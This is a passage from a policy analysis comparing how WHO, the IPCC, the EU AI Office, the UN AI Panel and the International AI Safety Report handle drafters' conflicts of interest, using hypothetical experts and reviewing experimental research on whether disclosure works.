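The guidance attached to the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) covers funders more directly. Ruth would have to declare her funders' relevant interests if these could seem to influence her unduly, and the IPCC encourages authors to disclose when in doubt. Her working group's bureau would probably find no conflict, since she would not gain directly from anything in the report. The IPCC also asks examiners to consider whether a person decides the text alone or shares the responsibility with a team. Ruth would therefore disclose more to the IPCC than to WHO, but the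 public would see only her employer's name, which is less than WHO would publish.

The Safety Report lists its writers with their employers, and it would list Ruth the same way. The openness principle in the UK government's document would justify adding a sentence about the foundation, but nobody is responsible for asking her for the facts. As a candidate to chair part of the EU Code, she would declare the funding if she understood "indirect" interests to include it. The AI Office would then have to accept or reject her outright. At the UN, she would decide for herself whether the funding was a conflict, and no named reviewer would check her answer.

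### A million dollars in vested shares

Karim left a lab for a university eighteen months ago and kept shares worth $1 million. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost him $100,000, nearly as much as Ruth earns in a year.

His holding is 200 times WHO's threshold, and his old job falls within its four-year look-back period. The IPCC's form has no threshold for shares, so he would list them there too. If he had sold all his shares last month, WHO would still ask about the job, while the IPCC would ask about an expired interest only if it could reasonably affect his behaviour now. The AI Office would learn about the job from his CV.

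WHO could ask Karim to leave whenever the group discussed something that affected his old employer. But almost every page of a text about the most capable models would affect that company, and WHO's guidelines recommend total exclusion when an expert's remaining contribution would have little value. The IPCC would first discuss whether he could sell the shares. He might be unable to sell for months if the company were newly listed, as many Anthropic employees have found. If he could neither sell nor step aside, the IPCC would exclude him unless it used its exception for unique contributions and published the conflict.

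Karim would fail the AI Office's test on any reading, since $1 million in a lab's shares could obviously affect his independence. The public would not hear about it, because the AI Office never proposed to publish the declarations of rejected candidates. The UN would require him to disclose the shares and report any later sale, but its resolution does not specify what should happen next. The Safety Report's principle on interests clearly covers shares, but if the writing team applied it as it has so far, readers would see only the name of his university.

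WHO is also the only one of the five that asks outsiders for information about candidates before it confirms them. In October 2024, for example, WHO published the names and short biographies of 15 people chosen for an advisory group on innovation in public health, and accepted comments by email until 22 October. If Karim had left the shares off his form, a former colleague could have told WHO about them.

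How much an owner could gain or lose from a text depends on how much the text changes the lab's value, as well as on the size of the holding. If a text lowered the lab's value by 0.1 per cent, Karim would lose $1,000 on a $1 million holding. A scientific summary that recommends no policy would seldom have even that much effect, but a code that sets out how labs can meet their legal duties might have more. This is a reason to be stricter with the EU Code's chairs than with the Safety Report's writers. An outsider who reads about the holding will still think of the $1 million, so Karim would have a perceived conflict in either case.

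### A serving lab employee

Ingrid leads a safety team at a lab, which pays her a salary and gives her new shares every year. Everyone can see where she works, so declaring it adds little. The five bodies differ most on how much of the drafting they let her do, which matters more than the declaration.

Which WHO rules apply to Ingrid depends on how WHO invites her. If she represents the lab, she fills out no declaration form and takes no part in the decisions. If WHO invites her as an independent expert, she must declare her job and her shares, which are a clear conflict of interest. The guidelines allow partial exclusion only so that the other members can hear from the best-qualified people. Ingrid could therefore present her research, answer questions and leave before the group wrote its recommendations.

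The IPCC would probably let her write, since it accepted an economist from Saudi Aramco as a lead author. The UN has appointed lab employees to the Panel, and its only limit on them is two per employer. The AI Office should have rejected her under its own test. The Safety Report has no rule that excludes her, but its Chair chooses the writers, and the 2026 edition lists no writers from a lab.

Another reason recusal would be awkward on the UN Panel is that the General Assembly requires candidates to commit to "participate substantially" in meetings, drafting and reviewing. A member who avoided all discussion of frontier models could hardly keep that commitment if the Panel wrote mostly about them that year. The Panel could interpret the duty loosely, or count work on other chapters towards it, but the resolution has no exception for members who recuse themselves.

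Ingrid would also see drafts before the lab's competitors did, an advantage that both WHO and the IPCC treat as a possible conflict. WHO asks experts to propose their own ways of reducing the problem. Ingrid might promise not to discuss drafts with the colleagues who plan the lab's response to regulation, though WHO could not easily check whether she kept that promise.

### A chair whose institute takes the host's money

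Paulo chairs the drafting of a text whose secretariat is based in a government ministry, and the same government gives his university institute a research grant. Kahl examined a real case of this kind, Britain's contract with Bengio's institute, Mila, though that money paid for work on the Safety Report itself.

WHO's rules fit Paulo best. Its form covers support for the expert's research unit from government bodies with an interest in the subject. The guidelines list the relationship between the expert's institution and WHO among the factors staff should consider. Staff should also make sure that a chair has no real or perceived conflict. WHO might well accept Paulo as a member and look for someone else to lead the group.

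At the IPCC he would have to satisfy the Conflict of Interest Committee before he could stand for election, and the exception for unique contributions does not apply to leaders. The committee would probably clear him. Public money pays for most climate research, so a rule against it would leave the IPCC with few candidates. The IPCC's policy gives private-sector research support as an example of a financial interest and does not mention public grants, although the form's question covers any organisation with an interest in the work. The committee's members would also not be judging a grant that their own organisation had paid.

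The Safety Report and the EU Code offer no such separation. The British government hosts the Safety Report's secretariat, appoints its Chair and would be the source of Paulo's grant, and the report's principles name nobody to examine his interests. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which funds research at many European universities. If the office had to decide whether a Commission grant had compromised Paulo, it would be judging its own institution's funding and would have a reason to find the grant harmless.

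The UN Panel's secretariat belongs to the UN, so the nearest equivalent would be a grant from a UN agency or from one of the Panel's donor governments. Paulo would have to disclose a grant that amounted to a conflict, but under the safeguards the UN describes in its FAQ, the public would not learn that his institute depended on a donor.

Paulo has no obvious reason to favour or oppose the labs. But he may hesitate to write that the ministry's testing programme works badly, or that the problem it funds him to study has become less urgent. An official from another department could judge this risk better than the ministry's own staff, with very little effort.

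### Whether philanthropic money creates a conflict

Of these four ties, people disagree most about Ruth's. Her funder seeks no profit, and she would not profit from the donor's shares.

One argument against calling it a conflict is that the grant may work against the donor's financial interest. Suppose the donor owns $5 billion of a lab's shares and funds researchers who favour strict rules. If those rules reduced the lab's value by 1 per cent, the donor would lose $50 million on top of the grant, so a donor who only wanted to protect the shares would not fund the researchers.

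Strict rules can also help a lab. A large company with hundreds of compliance staff may welcome duties that a smaller rival cannot afford, and rules that exclude rivals could raise the value of its shares. Outsiders can seldom tell in advance whether the rules would help or hurt the lab more. The donor's support for strict rules is therefore some evidence of good faith, but the donor may still have something to gain.

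Conflict-of-interest rules concern what the drafter, rather than the donor, could gain or lose, and Ruth could lose her job. If she concluded from the evidence that advanced AI is much less dangerous than her employer thinks, the foundation might admire her honesty and still spend its money on a more serious problem. Knowing why the foundation had made the grant would be enough to put pressure on her, even if it never threatened her or knew what she had written.

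Defenders of philanthropic funding reply that every expert depends on someone for income, including company researchers and government scientists. A body that excluded people like Ruth as well as lab employees would be left mostly with tenured professors, some of whom advise companies. Foundations also choose researchers who already agree with them, so Ruth may have held her opinions long before the grant. In that case the grant did not cause them, and the IPCC would treat the problem as bias and look for a co-author who disagrees with her.

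This reply is convincing for one drafter but less so for a whole team. Ten drafters who depend on the same foundation may each be sincere, but together they give its view of the risks more weight than it would otherwise have. None of the five sets of rules limits how many drafters may share a funder. A body that wanted to balance its team would need to know who funded each drafter, even if it never called any of the grants a conflict.

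WHO's *Declaration of Interest Policy for Experts* (2014) introduced a definition of "intellectual bias". Under the accompanying guidelines, experts may hold strong views without having a conflict. But if an expert helps to lead an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the issue, WHO may manage that role as an interest, because the expert could be expected to defend the organisation's position. Ruth's director might therefore face limits that Ruth would not. The distinction is sensible, but it would miss a junior researcher who feared for her job more than the director did.

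The UN Panel's critics at Umeå use a broader standard. Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel depended partly on a private fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth", whether or not the fund owned shares in a lab. A donor who made a fortune in technology may well see AI much as its builders do. But so many of the field's funders made their money in technology that this standard would cover most of them, including Coefficient, even if Dustin Moskovitz sold his Anthropic shares.

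How much a grant matters depends on the drafter's alternatives. Ruth can risk offending a foundation if five would gladly pay her or if she has a permanent post to return to, but not if she has a single funder and a contract that ends in June. A body could ask, in three lines on a form, what share of the drafter's salary the largest funder pays, when the money runs out, and whether the funder has taken a position on the subject. If the funder pays 60 per cent, the money runs out this summer, and the funder has taken a position, a reasonable outsider would have grounds to worry, whatever the funder owns.

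### Experiments on disclosure

WHO's guidelines say that publishing an expert's interests does not remove a conflict, but should let others apply "an appropriate degree of critical assessment" to the expert's views. This assumes that readers will discount the advice by roughly the right amount, and that disclosing an interest will not change the advice experts give. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions.

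In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. Some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses knew about that incentive.

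| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| High guess, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers whose interest was disclosed inflated their suggestions by about $4 more than those whose interest was secret. The guessers became more sceptical, but not enough to cancel out the extra inflation, so disclosure lowered their earnings and raised the advisers' earnings.

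The same three researchers offered two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser who expects the audience to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. Disclosure can also act as a moral licence, since advisers may feel that a listener who has been warned is responsible for the result. The researchers again found that audiences discounted biased advice too little, though audiences did better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

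People may also find it hard to ignore an adviser they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend the worse of two lotteries, which paid the adviser if the other person chose it. People trusted the advice less after the adviser disclosed this interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure fell when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published report decide in private, so this effect should matter more inside a drafting group, where a member must contradict a colleague in person.

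Later experiments did not always find that disclosure backfires. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013) that advisers were about as likely to lie with disclosure as without it. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could penalise advisers at some cost to themselves. The harm in the coin experiment may therefore depend on advisers facing no penalty for exaggerating.

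The most encouraging result concerns people who can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their clients' interests. More advisers turned it down when they would have to disclose it, and their clients received better advice. A drafter who can sell shares or decline a consultancy is in a similar position, but Ruth could avoid her conflict only by finding another employer.

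Studies of professional readers have had mixed results. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim, Christopher Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers varied each trial's quality and stated funding source. The odds that physicians would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Physicians marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones.

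*Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports another experiment, a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a journal of emergency medicine. The average quality rating was 2.70 out of 5 when reviewers saw the authors' disclosures and 2.74 when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers may have thought the interests harmless, or they may not have known how much to correct for them.

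The perverse effect is probably weaker for someone drafting an international report than for someone offering a guess about a jar. A drafter works on the text for months, has a reputation to lose, and may not know clearly what wording would benefit a funder. Co-authors and reviewers can also object to an exaggerated sentence. Even so, readers are no better at judging how much a foundation grant might have shifted a paragraph on loss of control.

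The experiments are therefore evidence against rules that require only disclosure, as the published rules of the Safety Report and the UN Panel do. They do not support secrecy, because readers cannot allow for an interest they don't know about. They suggest asking for declarations early enough for candidates to give up an interest, and attaching consequences to the answers. WHO already requires an assessment before an expert's involvement begins. It also aims for a majority of members without conflicts, so that members can compare a conflicted colleague's advice with advice from colleagues who have no conflict.

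### The cost of exclusion

The shortage of experts makes stricter rules harder to recommend. WHO advises its units to start with a large pool in case they have to limit or exclude some people, but few people have trained or tested the most capable models. IAP observes that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, some of which may look like conflicts but also give them the knowledge a panel needs. It concluded that rigid standards would not work.

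The rules can also deter people from taking part. When the climate panel wrote its policy, its task group considered the rules that international organisations apply to salaried staff and judged them "inappropriate for volunteer scientists and a potential barrier to participation" (IPCC, 2018). Most drafters of the AI texts are also volunteers. A researcher may be willing to give up evenings to unpaid drafting, but not to sell shares at a bad price or publish details of a spouse's income.

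How much a body loses by excluding people depends on whom it excludes. No serving lab employee helped draft the EU Code or the 2026 Safety Report, but the drafters of both still received comments from the labs. The argument that experts are too scarce to exclude is therefore weak for serving lab employees, at least for general reports. The UN had an even weaker case for including them because it had about 65 applicants for every place, though many may have lacked the necessary expertise.

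A cruder rule, banning everyone with a company post, would have excluded Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs CoastGIS in Cabo Verde, from the UN Panel, along with the employees of Google DeepMind and Meta. Her company probably has far less to gain from a chapter on frontier models than Meta has. In its policy, the IPCC gives geographic balance as one reason to keep the reporting burden low, and a strict ban could harm that balance if experts from poorer countries have fewer university posts available to them.

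Excluding people on philanthropic salaries would do even more harm. Without people like Ruth, a body would lose much of the expertise that exists outside the labs and depend more on what the labs choose to reveal. Few critics have asked for such an exclusion. A body could deal with much of the problem and keep the expertise through disclosure, a mix of funders, and recusal from passages about the funder or its investments.

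A body loses the least expertise when it bars people with conflicts from serving as chair. It needs only one or two chairs, and a good chair must be able to judge an argument but does not have to know how to train a model. Someone with a conflict can still contribute as an ordinary member or give evidence. WHO and the IPCC set stricter standards for their leaders than for other experts, and the Safety Report and the UN Panel could do the same without losing any specialists.
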